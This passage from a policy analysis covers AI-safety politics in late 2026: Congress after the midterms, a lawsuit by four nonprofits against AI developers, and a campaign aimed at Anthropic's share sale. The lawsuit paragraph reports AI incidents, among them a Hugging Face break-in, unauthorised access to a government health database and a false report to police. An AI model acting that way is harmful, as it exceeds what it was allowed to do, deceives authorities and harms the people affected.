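Extinction risk probably explains only a small part of the vote. According to ynet's summary of a *Politico* investigation, campaigners deliberately turned the abstract fear of extinction into arguments about jobs, children's safety and data centres. This was sensible because extinction had done badly in message tests, but it also meant that voters did not clearly instruct the new majority to prevent a loss of control. According to the same summary, Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in helped the campaign, but it does not measure how much.

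### A new majority and a lawsuit

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and legislators will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its leaders is Moran, the Republican who co-wrote the kill switch bill.

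Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which removes some advocates' main objection to the June draft. It would also require companies to disclose how they use AI to build better AI, and auditors to examine this. Coxon and Amodei had both stressed the danger of such recursive self-improvement in September, so the new clauses may reflect their warnings. But the danger was already familiar in Washington, and Anthropic itself had cited it in June when calling for the option of a pause. A Democratic victory also made it easier for Trahan to ask for more.

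After Democrats won a majority, it was still unclear who would write the laws on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide because its winning candidates hold such different views. Trump, who is still president, can also veto bills.

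Four nonprofits went to court instead, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco on 12 November and asking for an order under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack, then lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the plaintiffs win, the summer's break-ins will have contributed more to the result than September's warnings, because lawyers can present evidence of such events without first convincing a judge that AI might cause human extinction.

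### An appeal to investors

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic" statement. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for caution to win trust while dropping its commitments. In February the company had removed a promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

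The statement had at least 80 prominent signatories that day (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*) and about 430 by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). The total passed 1,000 by 24 November, so most signed after the sale. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates. Some signatories wanted AI to advance faster, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

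Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also appealed to investors, but they still bought Anthropic's shares, which the company sold at $83 each. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) reported strong early demand. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) reported that the price later fell from its first-day high, though this often happens with new shares.

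This was a poor test of whether such warnings can influence investors. Banks normally agree the price with a company the evening before trading starts, so buyers had only hours to react to the statement. They had also known about the alleged dangers for months. Anthropic's filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. The signatories considered that process dangerous, but an investor could see it as a reason to buy. Shareholders would also keep the profits but share the harm from any catastrophe with everyone else.

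Technology shares fell after the midterms because traders feared that Democratic victories would slow the construction of data centres, Irwin and colleagues reported. A threat to next year's revenue evidently worried investors more than a warning about survival, so advocates who want to influence them may do better by making regulation likely.

### Which company to trust, if any

The statement came during a disagreement among people who share the same fear. One group wants to persuade AI developers to stop making their systems more capable, while the other wants the companies it considers most responsible to stay ahead. On 10 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks described this as a clash over strategy. Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic, which had built its identity on being a responsible developer.

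Those who want a careful company in the lead argue that if it stops alone, a less careful one will build the same systems. A leader can also test its models longer and show governments which precautions are practical. But this works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead when a model looks dangerous. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause gives critics a good reason to doubt that Anthropic would. They also argue that a company trying to stay first pushes its competitors to hurry.

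Asking everyone to stop avoids that problem but requires agreement among companies and governments that distrust each other. The two groups therefore disagree largely about whether a leading company is less likely to restrain itself than its rivals are to accept common limits. Public First complicates the dispute because some of its money came from Anthropic and Amodei, so advocates who consider Anthropic reckless have still gained from the election of candidates the company helped to fund.

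Opponents of regulation can use the same connections. In a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox described the publicity firm that sought interviews for Coxon as part of a network promoting fear of AI to Anthropic's advantage. Wilcox accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger and pointed to the safety commitments it had revised. The Center for AI Safety pointed to the same commitments when it accused the company of doing too little about the danger.
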